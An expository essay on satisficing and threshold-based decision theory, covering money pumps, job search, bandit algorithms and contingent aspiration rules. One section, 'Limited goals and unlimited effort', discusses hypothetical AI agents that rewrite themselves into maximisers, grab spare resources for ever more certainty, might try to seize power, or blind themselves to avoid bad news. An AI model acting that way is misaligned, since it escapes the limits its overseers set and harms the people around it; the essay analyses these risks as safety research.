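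Suppose the bill in the example of options A and B is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000, so *U*(*x*) = *x*/1,000. Option A has a 10% chance of covering the bill and B has a 50% chance, so she prefers B. If she can find out what B will pay before she chooses, her chance of success rises to 55%. The extra 5 percentage points are worth the same to her as 50 in money, so she values the information exactly as much as someone whose utility is proportional to money.

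Other beliefs about *T* lead to other attitudes to risk. If she thinks small bills are the most likely, each extra unit of money adds less to her chance of success than the one before, so she avoids risk. If she thinks *T* is probably close to what she already has, she is cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses, as people often are in experiments.

She can also learn the size of the bill. If she learns it before choosing, she takes A when the bill is 100 or less and B when it is larger, and her chance of success is again 55%. The news changes the figure she aims for, but her goal is still to cover the bill. To exploit her, a trader would have to mislead her about what she owes.

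It is less clear what *T* stands for when there is no bill. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it might be the value of walking away from the decision, a threshold the agent knows only imperfectly, or a standard of what she can fairly expect. They admit none of these fully convinces them.

The result also requires the options and the benchmark to be independent. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) describes expected utility as the special case in which they are. Suppose two tickets depend on the same coin toss, and one pays 1,000 on heads while the other pays 1,000 on tails. Any ordinary utility function for money values them equally. But if a woman wants to do at least as well as her neighbour, who holds the heads ticket, the heads ticket is certain to succeed and the tails ticket has only a 50% chance. Targets can also depend on the state of the world, as when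 someone wants a higher return in a year of high inflation.

Bordley and LiCalzi consider an agent whose target shifts towards the outcome she is judging. This dependence is harmless as long as the target never moves the whole way, because she makes the same choices as if it had stayed fixed. Suppose her target starts at 100 and moves halfway towards each outcome she judges. An outcome of 200 raises it to 150, which 200 still meets, and an outcome of 60 lowers it to 80, which 60 still misses. The agent who started with a sure 50 in the money pump was different, because acquiring a sure sum raised her threshold from below that sum to above it.

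### Limited goals and unlimited effort

An agent with a step utility can get a utility of at most 1, so one might expect her to reduce her effort once success is likely. Writers on artificial intelligence have debated whether she would, because a machine with a modest goal sounds safer than one that always seeks more.

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a machine that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If it can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximiser may be an easy way to reach that level, since a maximiser will usually do at least as well. In an example from a reader of the post, Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and is about to play a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and then 10 if she turns that down. As a satisficer she would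 accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she turns herself into one.

Other readers pointed out that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. The example also depends on her threshold being on expected value. If she wanted to end up with at least 9 paperclips, she would have a 50% chance of success whether she took the 9 or held out for the 10, so she would have no reason to change.

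Placing the threshold on outcomes also protects an agent from some absurd gambles. One reader imagined a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips. This gamble yields 10 paperclips on average, so it satisfies an agent who wants 9 on average, even though it will almost certainly produce none. An agent who wants to end up with 9 would much rather have 9 for certain.

But as another reader observed, an agent with a step utility is already a maximiser. Armstrong agreed, and concluded that the remaining disagreement was about words. Such an agent maximises her chance of success, which can nearly always go a little higher.

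The Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates this with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In the example, the broom gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become surer. It may keep fetching water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

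The same thing can happen with money. Suppose the seller has received $20,000 in cash and needs $15,000 of it. There is a 1% chance that thieves will take it all on the way to the bank, and someone offers to tell her which road to avoid, which would cut the risk to 0.1%. The tip is worth about $180 to someone who values every dollar equally. The seller would pay up to $5,000, more than 25 times that amount, because money above her threshold has no other use to her. She would have paid nothing to learn what option B was worth.

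Raising the chance of success doesn't always lead to extreme actions. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that a satisficing machine might avoid trying to seize power because people would oppose it and it might fail, whereas they might grant a modest request. A machine that was sure of winning would not have this reason to hold back.

The agent could add a second threshold, on the chance of success, and accept any plan that is at least 95% likely to work. She could then stop there, but she wouldn't have to, because a plan with a 99.999% chance also passes. Armstrong considered a stricter rule, requiring a machine never to let its expected utility fall below its aspiration level again. He concluded that the machine would blind itself or switch itself off so that no new information could lower its estimate.

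## What is lost when the goal proves easy or nearly impossible

An agent can lose much more by freezing her threshold when she has to search for her options than when she can see them all. In a search, the threshold determines when she stops looking as well as what she picks.

### One threshold in several markets

Suppose a worker is looking for a job. Each period she pays a search cost *c* and gets one offer, worth *X* to her, which she must accept or refuse before seeing the next. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, showed that if she knows how the offers are distributed, she should set a single threshold *r* and accept the first offer that reaches it.

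Like the acceptance price of Simon's seller, *r* should equal what she expects to end up with, after further search costs, if she refuses the current offer and searches in the best way from then on. She has no deadline, so *r* is the same in every period. One round of search costs her *c* and leaves her with the better of the new offer and *r*, so

$$r = -c + E[\max(X, r)]$$

and therefore

$$c = E[\max(X - r,\, 0)]$$

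This mirrors the rule for a buyer's highest acceptable price. She sets it so that the cost of getting one more offer equals the average amount by which that offer would beat it, counting offers that don't beat it as zero.

If offers are spread evenly between 0 and *b*, the right side works out as (*b* − *r*)²/2*b*, which gives

$$r = b - \sqrt{2bc}$$

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.02, her best threshold is 0.80. On average she sees five offers, which cost her 0.10, and accepts one worth 0.90, so she is left with 0.80.

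Now suppose she freezes her threshold at 0.80 and the market turns out to be different:

| Highest offer in the market | Best threshold, which is also her average return from using it | Average return with the threshold frozen at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.81 | 0.63 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | falls without limit |

In the richest market she accepts 60% of all offers, so she usually stops after one or two. With the best threshold she would have looked at about seven offers and ended up with 0.35 more. She loses a fifth of what she could have had in this market, but she still does far better than she expected when she chose 0.80.

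In the poorest market no offer can reach 0.80, and she pays 0.02 per period forever. After 18 refusals she has spent 0.36, as much as a sensible searcher would have gained. A goal that is only just within reach can also lead to a large loss. If the highest offer is 0.81, only one offer in 81 is good enough, so on average she spends 1.62 to get a job worth about 0.81. If the highest offer is 0.9, the frozen threshold costs her only 0.04. A small error about the market does little harm until the threshold is close to the best offer available, and then the losses grow very quickly.

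McCall likewise contrasts the overoptimistic worker, who searches too long, with the overpessimistic one, who stops too soon or never starts. He adds that people's failure to adapt could help explain why unemployment persists in recessions. In his model, a worker can also stay out of the market. If staying at home is worth 0.40 to her, she shouldn't search in the poorest market, because the best search there is worth only 0.36.

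### Learning the market from the offers

The worker could learn from her offers that she is in a poor market. Suppose she starts out thinking that the highest possible offer is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2. If her first five offers are all below 0.5, she should be 97% sure that the maximum is 0.5, and she will have spent only 0.10 to learn this. With a frozen threshold, she can reach this conclusion and still keep searching.

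She is less likely to find out that her goal is too easy. Any offer above 1 proves that she is in the richest market, but it also meets her threshold, so she accepts it and stops. If she could raise her threshold, she could turn down an offer of 1.2 and expect 1.72 from searching further.

Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, studied this kind of learning from the buyer's side. He thought it absurd to assume that consumers know the distribution of prices they face. His buyer knows which prices are possible but has only an initial opinion about how common each is. After each quotation, she revises that opinion and decides whether to buy or visit another shop.

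As a shopper searches, she generally becomes willing to accept a wider range of prices, because the high prices she has seen discourage her. Rothschild proved that she will always buy within some finite number of shops, because if she reaches the last of them without buying, she will be discouraged enough to accept any price there. A worker who holds out for 0.80 in a market where no offer exceeds 0.5 will never accept one, however long the search lasts.

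A buyer may do best to accept a high price and refuse a lower one, which no single threshold allows. Suppose she believes that either every shop charges €30, or nine shops in ten charge €10 and the rest charge €20. Each visit costs her €1. If the first shop quotes €30, she knows every other shop charges the same, so she buys. If it quotes €20, she knows the next shop will charge €11 on average, so she leaves to try it.

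A single threshold still works at each stage if her beliefs have a Dirichlet form, which roughly means that she treats her initial opinion as a tally of prices seen earlier and adds each new price to it. Rothschild called this "quite a special case", but suspected that the results hold more widely.

A buyer becomes less demanding when she learns that low prices are rarer than she thought. But if a seller could arrange for her to visit several expensive shops first, she would take their prices as a fair sample and agree to pay him more.

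### Betting everything on a distant goal

When the worker's goal was out of reach, she lost a little at a time, whereas a gambler with a distant goal may lose everything at once.

Suppose a woman has 25 and a frozen threshold of 100. She can bet any amount she has, and each bet has a 0.4 chance of doubling her stake and a 0.6 chance of losing it. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that when the odds are against her in such a game, no strategy gives her a better chance of reaching the threshold than "bold play", which means staking everything she has, or just enough to reach the threshold if that is less.

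She therefore stakes her 25 and, if she wins, stakes the resulting 50. She reaches 100 with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Smaller bets give her a worse chance:

| How she bets | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|
| Everything, twice | 16% |
| 25 at a time | 12% |
| 5 at a time | 0.2% |
| 1 at a time | about 6 in 100 trillion |

Every bet loses a fifth of the stake on average, and a cautious player has to make so many bets that she will almost certainly run out of money before reaching her goal.

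Bold play is the right choice for someone who cares only about reaching 100, but it reduces her expected wealth from 25 to 16. If 100 was only a rough guess at what she could hope for, she loses 9 on average by pursuing it. If she learns that her chance of winning each bet is only 0.1, she still bets, because otherwise she has no chance of reaching 100. Her probability of reaching it is then 0.01, and her expected wealth falls to 1.

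She does adapt her bets to the odds. If her chance of winning each bet were 0.6, she would switch to betting 1 at a time, which would succeed more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 36% for bold play.

Whether bold play is foolish depends on what she could do with 25. If she needs 100 for the last seat on a boat out of a besieged city, and nothing else she could buy would help her, keeping the 25 is no better than losing it. Similarly, a bird that would starve on its average catch has good reason to gamble on a large one. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, cite studies in which animals tended to prefer variable food sources when they expected to get less food than they needed, and reliable ones when they expected to get enough.

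People may gamble in this way even when they have much less reason to meet the goal. In *Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making* (2009), Richard Larrick, Chip Heath and George Wu found that people with a specific, challenging goal took more risks than people told to do their best. One explanation is that people treat the goal as a reference point and gamble to avoid falling short of it.

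The gambler bets recklessly because she treats 99 as no better than nothing. If she valued every unit up to 100 and ignored only the excess, she would keep her 25, because betting would leave her with 16 on average. An agent can therefore ignore anything above her threshold without becoming reckless below it.

### Realistic and ambitious aspirations

Someone who makes the same kind of choice every day can learn from her results. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) asked how such a person should adjust her aspiration level. She relies only on her memory of what she has tried and how well it turned out. She doesn't know what her options are worth, assigns no probabilities and makes no plans.

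She gives each option *a* the score

$$U(a) = n_a\,(\bar{x}_a - H)$$

where *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of times she has tried it, *x̄<sub>a</sub>* is its average result so far, and *H* is her aspiration level. An option she has never tried scores 0. Each time, she chooses the option with the highest score.

Suppose she eats out every day at one of two restaurants, and a meal is always worth 4 to her at the first and 6 at the second. If she freezes her level, what happens depends on where she set it:

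| Frozen level | What she does in the long run | Average value of a meal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | always eats at whichever restaurant she tried first | 4 or 6 |
| 5 | always eats at the better one | 6 |
| 10 | eats at the better one 60% of the time | 5.2 |
| 100 | eats at the better one 50.5% of the time | 5.01 |

With a level of 3, either restaurant gets a positive score after one meal, so she never tries the other. With a level of 10, every visit lowers a restaurant's score, and she keeps switching to the one with the smaller total shortfall. A meal at the first falls short by 6 and a meal at the second by 4, so she visits the second three times for every two visits to the first. With a level of 100, the two shortfalls are almost equal, so she does little better than she would by choosing at random.

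Gilboa and Schmeidler call a rule for adjusting the level "realistic" if it moves the level towards the best average result so far:

$$H_{\text{new}} = \alpha H_{\text{old}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\bar{x}_{\text{best}}$$

with *α* between 0 and 1. If the diner starts at 10 and follows this rule, her level drops towards 6. As it does so, the better restaurant disappoints her less and less, while each meal at the worse one still falls short by about 2. Eventually she eats at the better one almost every day.

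Realism alone isn't enough. If she starts at 3 and tries the worse restaurant first, her level rises towards 4 but never passes it, so she never leaves that restaurant. She also needs to be "ambitious". She can start with a high level, so that she tries everything before it comes down, or she can occasionally set her level a fixed amount above her best average, doing so less and less often but never stopping. If she has been getting 4 and raises her level to 5, the worse restaurant's score turns negative, so she tries the other one and discovers the 6.

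A high starting aspiration level and occasional increases in the level both work when results vary from day to day. If the starting level is high enough, the share of choices that go to the best option approaches 100% with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. How high it must be depends on the options, which the decision maker doesn't know. With occasional increases, the share approaches 100% with a probability of 1 from any starting level. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations".

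They also ask what aspiration level a parent would choose for a child if the parent cared about both how well the child did and how happy the child felt. Too high a level constantly frustrates the child and leads them to discard good choices, while too low a level leads them to settle for bad ones. They take this as a further reason to adjust the level to experience.

Whenever the diner's level changes, she must also rescore every meal she remembers against the new level. If she kept her original verdicts, a very high starting level might leave the better restaurant with such a bad record that she never went back, even once her level had become reasonable. The result for a high starting level would then fail, although the result for occasional increases would still hold.

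These theorems describe the long run, and they assume a finite number of options and a problem that repeats in the same form. With infinitely many unrelated options, a diner with a high aspiration level could keep trying new restaurants forever. The theorems are also of little use to someone who sells only one house.

Adjusting the level can also do harm. In *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000), Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin studied a simpler learner, who becomes more likely to repeat a choice that has just paid more than her level and less likely to repeat one that has paid less. Her level drifts towards the payoffs she has been getting. This drift keeps her from being dissatisfied with even the best option, but it can also lead to "probability matching", where she chooses options roughly in proportion to how often they succeed.

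Suppose someone has to guess whether a light will come on at the left or the right, and it comes on at the left 70% of the time. If she always guessed left, she would be correct 70% of the time. If she guesses left only 70% of the time, she is correct 58% of the time. Once her aspiration level has settled near her average payoff, the payoff from any wrong guess falls below it, so each wrong guess of left pushes her back towards guessing right. The diner is less prone to this because she judges a restaurant by its whole record, not just by her latest meal.

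### What fixed-threshold algorithms guarantee

Computer scientists call the diner's problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards, and sees only the reward of the arm she picks. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward she loses on average by not choosing the best arm every time.

*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* analyses an algorithm with the diner's scoring rule and a fixed level. If at least one arm has an average above the level, the algorithm eventually chooses only such arms. Shinriki and colleagues tested the case where no arm does. They simulated 1,000 problems with eight arms, each of which paid 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, and set the level to 1. No arm's average could exceed 1, so the algorithm never settled on an arm, and its regret grew in proportion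 to the number of choices.

They then let the algorithm lower the level when the evidence showed it was too high. Suppose the better of two arms has paid off 60% of the time and the worse one 40% of the time. After ten tries of the worse arm, the algorithm lowers the level from 1 to 0.76. After fifty tries with the same averages, it lowers the level to just over 0.60. In the simulations, this led to much less regret than the fixed level did. But the method never raises the level above its starting value, so it can't correct a goal that was too easy.

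An algorithm can also cope with an impossible threshold without changing it. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, measure failure by how far each chosen arm's average *r*(*A<sub>t</sub>*) falls below a fixed threshold *S*:

$$\text{satisficing regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{S - r(A_t),\, 0\}$$

where *A<sub>t</sub>* is the arm chosen in round *t*. A large shortfall counts for more than a small one, unlike with a step utility, but a surplus counts for nothing and can't make up for a shortfall in another round.

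Their algorithm, SELECT, works in stages. It first runs an ordinary learning algorithm to look for the best arm, then picks one of that algorithm's choices at random. It tries this arm many times and calculates a cautious estimate of its average reward, called a lower confidence bound. SELECT keeps choosing the arm as long as this estimate stays at or above *S*; otherwise, it starts a new stage with a longer search.

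If the best arm's average is above *S*, the expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. An ordinary learning algorithm doesn't achieve this, because it keeps trying inferior arms occasionally to check that none of them is better. If no arm reaches *S*, SELECT keeps returning to the ordinary algorithm, and SELECT's average regret per round, measured against the best arm, shrinks towards zero.

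The unlimited losses in the simulations of Shinriki and colleagues came partly from the fixed threshold and partly from the unadjusted algorithm's lack of a good way to choose among arms that all fell short of it. SELECT looks for the best arm in that case. Similarly, the worker in the poorest job market could keep 0.80 as her standard for a good job while accepting the best offer she could reasonably expect to find.

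SELECT's guaranteed limit on satisficing regret weakens as the best arm's margin over the threshold shrinks. For *K* arms and a margin of Δ, Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a limit lower than roughly *K*/Δ. If the best arm beats the threshold by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the unavoidable loss may be about ten times as large. As in the job market with a highest offer of 0.81, pursuing a barely attainable goal leads to large losses.

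The measure also does not count what the learner gives up when the goal is easy. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two arms average 0.6 and 0.9. A learner who chooses the first arm 1,000 times has a satisficing regret of zero, but she has earned 300 less than she could have.

The guarantee also assumes that the arms never change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, study arms whose averages change at unknown times, though at least one arm is always above the threshold. They prove that, in general, even a single change makes a fixed limit on regret impossible. With *L* stable periods over *T* rounds, the lowest satisficing regret an algorithm can guarantee grows in proportion to *L* log *T*. The learner must keep checking that her current arm is still good enough, and over a longer run she needs stronger evidence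 to avoid being misled by chance.

This growth is slow, since going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles log *T*. Keeping up with the best arm at every moment is harder, and the regret guarantees of the standard methods grow roughly with the square root of *LT*, or about 32-fold over the same range. A fixed threshold can therefore reduce the losses from learning even in a changing world, if it stays achievable. Zhang and colleagues also describe a case in which the fixed limit still holds: one arm stays above the threshold throughout, and no arm that meets the threshold ever drops below it.

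### When the surplus is worth nothing

The learner who earned 300 less lost something only if she had a use for the 300. Feng and colleagues describe settings where people mostly care about reaching a standard. A retailer, for example, may aim to keep its products in stock 90% to 95% of the time, because shortages drive customers away and the ideal stock level is difficult and expensive to find.

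Exceeding a standard can even be harmful. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026) give the learner a limited budget that every choice reduces. In one of their examples, a cloud service operator wants at least 95% of requests answered within 100 milliseconds. A higher percentage may bring users no meaningful benefit and use computing power the operator will need later.

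Suppose the operator has 100 units of computing power to last 100 days. One configuration answers 96% of requests in time and uses 1 unit a day. Another answers 99.9% in time but uses 2 units a day, so the service would run out of computing power after 50 days. Learning that 99.9% is achievable therefore gives the operator no reason to aim for it.

The budget also makes the target harder to meet, because consumption varies and a configuration that fits the budget on average may still use it up early. The algorithm in the paper therefore holds back part of the budget. If some mixture of choices within the budget meets the threshold on average, the algorithm's expected satisficing regret again stays below a fixed limit.

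Many everyday goals shouldn't change when they become easier to exceed. A patient who takes a drug to bring her blood pressure down to a healthy level shouldn't aim lower just because the drug works unusually well. Someone who has decided to drink no more than two glasses of wine because she is driving home shouldn't drink more when she learns that the bar is free. The free bar doesn't change her reason for the limit, and she needs the limit for situations like this.

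The worker in the richest job market might defend her threshold of 0.80 in a similar way, by saying that she values her time and is glad to have finished early. Her equation shows how much she would have to value it. For 0.80 to be the best threshold when offers go up to 2, each offer would have to cost her

$$c = \frac{(2 - 0.8)^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.36$$

which is 18 times the cost she started with. If searching really is that unpleasant for her, she has lost nothing by stopping early. If each offer still costs her 0.02, she has given up 0.35 for a figure that she chose for a different market.

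## Thresholds that depend on evidence by a rule fixed in advance

The worker who kept 0.80 in every market could instead have set a threshold for each one in advance. Suppose she knows before she starts that the highest offer in her market is 0.5, 1 or 2, and that a trade paper will soon report which. She can decide now to hold out for 0.36, 0.80 or 1.72, respectively. The report may then change her threshold without changing her rule. If the three markets are equally likely, she expects to end up with 0.96 after search costs. If she held out for 0.80 in every market, she would search forever in the poorest one, because no offer there reaches 0.80.

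Her rule is a contingent threshold, which is a function *g* that gives a threshold *g*(*s*) for each state of the world *s*. She chooses *g* before she learns which state she is in. A frozen threshold is the special case where *g*(*s*) is the same in every state.

### One utility function for all the states

An agent with a contingent threshold has a step utility that depends on the state as well as the outcome:

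$$u(x, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \ge g(s) \\ 0 & \text{if } x < g(s) \end{cases}$$

This function never changes. News only tells her which part of it applies. Before the news, she picks the option *X* with the highest overall chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(X \ge g(s) \mid s)$$

Bordley and LiCalzi use this formula for an investor who sets one target for high inflation and another for low inflation. Suppose she wants her savings to gain 3% in purchasing power. If prices rise by 2%, she needs a return of about 5.1%, and if they rise by 8%, she needs about 11.2%. The return she needs changes with inflation, but the gain in purchasing power she requires is frozen at 3%. If she had instead frozen the required return at 5%, she could have met it when prices rose by 8% and still lost nearly 3% of her purchasing power.

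A trader can't use such a threshold to sell the agent a series of swaps that returns her to her original holdings, minus the fees. If she pays for a swap only when it raises her overall chance of success, the full series would have to leave her with a better chance than she started with. But having less money can't improve her chance of reaching any threshold, so she must refuse at least one of the swaps.

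The argument also covers trades made after the news. Let *E* be something she might learn, and let *V* be her chance of success with a holding *f*. Then

$$V(f) = P(E)\,V(f \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,V(f \mid \text{not } E)$$

A swap she makes after learning *E* raises the first term and doesn't change the second. It therefore also raises her chance of success as judged before she learned *E*, so a trader can't profit from a conflict between her earlier and later judgments.

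She may still pay fees that she later regrets. Suppose she needs 95 if the market is rich and 45 if it is poor, and she thinks a rich market is 60% likely. She has a sure 50. As in the pump on a sum of money, a trader will swap the 50 for an even chance of 100 or 0, or swap that gamble back for the 50, charging 1 each time.

| What she does | Chance of success if the market is rich | Chance of success if it is poor | Overall chance |
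|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the sure 50 | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Buys the gamble and keeps it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Buys the gamble, but swaps it back if the market is poor | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| Waits for the news and buys the gamble only if the market is rich | 50% | 100% | 70% |

If she considers only the swap in front of her, she buys the gamble now. If she then learns that the market is poor, she pays to swap back and is left with 48. She now knows that 45 is enough and has no reason to buy the gamble again, so the trader can't repeat the cycle as a money pump requires. If she learns instead that the market is rich, she keeps the gamble, which gives her a 50% chance of success, whereas the sure 50 would give her none. If she knows that the trader will still be there after the news, she can wait, which gives her the same 70% chance of success and saves her both fees if the market is poor.

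A fixed *g* doesn't prevent every change of mind. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, explains that an agent's earlier and later choices agree if her attitude to risk stays fixed and she updates her probabilities by conditioning. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proves the connection. It depends on Savage's sure-thing principle, by which, if two options have the same result in some states, what that result is shouldn't affect the choice between them.

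In Siniscalchi's example of what can go wrong, an urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. A woman wins a prize if a green ball is drawn. If it isn't green, she can bet on amber or on blue to win the same prize. She judges each plan by its lowest possible chance of winning. She plans to bet on blue, because she would then win with any of the 60 blue and green balls, whereas with a plan to bet on amber she might win with only the 30 amber ones. But once she hears that the ball isn't green, she bets on amber, because there may be no blue balls. She wanted the same prize throughout, so a better rule for her threshold wouldn't have helped.

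Castagnoli and LiCalzi show that an agent obeys the sure-thing principle exactly when she can be described as maximising her chance of beating a target of this kind, provided that at least three states matter to her and her preferences meet a few technical conditions. The target may be uncertain and may vary with the state, but the same one applies to every option she compares.

### What the rule may depend on

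Writing a rule down in advance isn't enough to make it safe. The agent in the original pump could have written down "95 while I hold a sure sum, 45 while I hold a gamble," followed that rule perfectly, and still lost money in every round.

The argument above allows *g* to depend on outside facts about what is achievable, but not on the agent's holdings, her past trades or the offers open to her. The pump violates this condition because the threshold depends on what she holds, which the trader changes. Each swap therefore also changes what counts as success, so her chance of success is no longer a single quantity that has to rise with every swap.

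Bleichrodt (2006), in *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set*, gives the example of a patient who has either disease A or disease B but doesn't know which. His current treatment would give him 10 more years of life with A and 15 with B. If these figures are his standard, a new treatment that offers 8 years with A or 12 with B falls short either way, while one that offers 10 with A or 9 with B meets the standard only if he has A. This standard depends on the disease, which no seller can change. But if he switched treatments and then adopted the new one as his standard, the standard would depend on his own choice.

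The difference matters for explaining behavior as well as for money pumps. Bleichrodt cites a proof by the decision theorist Peter Wakker that reference points can explain people's usual departures from expected utility only if the reference points change from one decision to another. Variation across states alone is not enough.

Offers are harder to classify, because they are also evidence of what people will pay. The worker's rule depends on the highest offer in the market, which is an outside fact even though she may learn about it from the offers she gets. She can use every offer to revise her beliefs about the market, but she must not let the offer itself set the threshold. Suppose her threshold is normally 45 but rises to 95 whenever someone advertises an offer of 95. A trader could advertise such an offer with conditions she can't meet, sell her the gamble, withdraw the advertisement,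 and charge her again to go back to a sure sum.

The condition is stricter than necessary. Bordley and LiCalzi's target that moves halfway towards each outcome violates it but does no harm. *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility* (Sugden 2003) allows the reference point to be an uncertain prospect, and a restricted version of its theory rules out cycles of choice under weak further assumptions. But each exception needs its own proof, whereas an agent can check the condition just by listing what her rule depends on.

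Many fund managers work under a contingent threshold, because their clients judge them against a stock-market index. A 15% gain is a failure if the index gains 20%, while a 14% loss is a success if the index loses 15%. De Giorgi and Post (2008), in *Loss Aversion with a State-dependent Reference Point*, argue that such a manager compares her portfolio with what the index did in the same circumstances, so she can avoid every shortfall by copying the index. In a rival theory, she compares every possible outcome with every other, and would feel a loss even if she copied the index, because the market might have done better.

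The client also chooses the index, so the manager can't switch to an easier one after a bad year. In De Giorgi and Post's model, loss aversion affects people's choices only when something outside their control fixes at least part of their reference point. If they could choose it with complete freedom, they would make the same choices as they would without one.

### When an opponent chooses the evidence

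A trader who can't change the facts may still be able to choose which ones the agent sees. Suppose a house seller has decided that her threshold will be the average price of the recent sales she knows about. Ten houses like hers sold last year for an average of $18,000, and the four cheapest averaged $13,000. A buyer who shows her only those four lowers her threshold by $5,000 without lying.

Firms can use true information in a similar way. In *Advertising and attachment*, Karle and Schumacher (2017) study a monopolist whose advertisements contain only verifiable information about how well a product suits each buyer. The advertisements change what loss-averse buyers are willing to pay by shifting their reference point. In *Creating Attachment through Advertising*, Karle finds that such buyers will pay most when the firm discloses only some of the product's attributes.

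An opponent can also profit by choosing when to reveal information. Suppose the trader in the table already knows the market is poor. He can sell the agent the gamble while she still thinks the market is probably rich, then show her the news and charge her to go back. He earns 2, and she gets nothing useful for it.

If her threshold depended directly on the latest report she had seen, the trader could profit even more. He could show her an optimistic report, sell her the gamble, show her a pessimistic report, sell her the sure sum, and start again. This is the original money pump, except that her threshold changes with the reports instead of with her holdings. Fixing the rule in advance doesn't prevent this if the trader supplies the evidence the rule depends on.

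The seller can protect herself by naming her source as well as her rule. If she decides to use the average of all ten sales in the public register, the buyer can't change the figure by showing her four of them. She can also treat his selection as evidence. If he had all ten prices and showed her only four low ones, the other six were probably higher. Similarly, the agent who thinks the market is probably rich should ask why the trader is eager to sell before the news. If he makes this offer only when he knows the market is poor, his offer means that the market is poor, and she should keep her 50.

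She is still vulnerable to someone who knows more than she does, since she may misjudge his motives. But if her threshold depends on the state of the market and she weighs reports correctly, she can't expect her beliefs to swing one way and then back, because if she did, she should already have adjusted them.

### Passing an aspiration from step to step

The worker learned everything she needed from a single report, but an agent that acts over many steps usually learns a little at each one, so a complete list of thresholds could become very long. The algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* avoids this by calculating each threshold only when the agent needs it. Its aspirations concern the expected total of some quantity, such as the number of apples a household robot brings home, and it doesn't assume that more is better.

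The algorithm starts with a model of the agent's surroundings. The model contains a finite number of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the amount that each step adds to the total. The agent can never return to a state it has left.

Working backwards from the end, the algorithm finds each state's feasible range, which runs from the lowest to the highest expected total the agent can still collect from that state. To find an action's range, it adds what the step itself contributes to the range of each state the action may lead to, then averages the results, weighted by the states' probabilities. The user then chooses an initial aspiration, which must overlap with the starting state's feasible range.

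Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state where the agent can get anything from 0 to 4, or to one where it can get anything from 0 to 36. The step itself adds nothing, so the action's range is 0 to 20. If the aspiration is 10, it lies halfway up this range. The algorithm passes it on by keeping the same relative position in whichever state comes next:

$$\lambda = \frac{e - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}, \qquad e(s') = V_{\min}(s') + \lambda\,\bigl(V_{\max}(s') - V_{\min}(s')\bigr)$$

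where *e* is the action's aspiration, *Q*<sub>min</sub> and *Q*<sub>max</sub> are the ends of the action's range, and *V*<sub>min</sub> and *V*<sub>max</sub> are the ends of the next state's range. Here *λ* is 0.5, so the new aspiration is 2 in the poor state and 18 in the rich one.

| | Result in the poor state | Result in the rich state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration passed on in proportion | 2 | 18 | 10 |
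| Aspiration frozen at 10 | at most 4 | 10 | at most 7 |

With a frozen aspiration, the agent can't reach 10 in the poor state, and it doesn't make up the shortfall in the rich one because it stops at 10. The proportional rule meets the original aspiration on average. Aiming for 4 in the poor state and 16 in the rich one would too, but the agent would then have to get as much as it could from the poor state, which is the kind of extreme action the paper is meant to avoid.

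The averages match in general because the ends of the action's range are averages of the ends of the later ranges. The points 30% of the way up each later range therefore average to the point 30% of the way up the action's range. If each later aspiration is met on average, so is the current one, and the same reasoning applies at every step, working backwards from the last to the first.

A simpler rule would subtract what the agent has already received from its target, but the average total can then exceed the target. Suppose the target is 10 and a coin toss brings either 15, after which the agent can collect nothing more, or 1, after which it can collect up to 9 more. Under the subtraction rule, the agent ends with 15 on heads and 10 on tails, an average of 12.5. Under the proportional rule, it aims for only 4 more on tails to offset the overshoot on heads, so the totals are 15 and 5, which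 average 10. Because this rule meets the target only on average, it is of little use to someone who needs 10 whichever way the coin lands, for example to pay a bill.

The agent also has to choose between actions. Suppose its aspiration is still 10, but the first action can yield 0 to 6 and the second 12 to 20. The algorithm gives each action the feasible aspiration closest to 10, which is 6 for the first and 12 for the second. It then takes the first action with probability one third and the second with probability two thirds, which again gives an average of 10.

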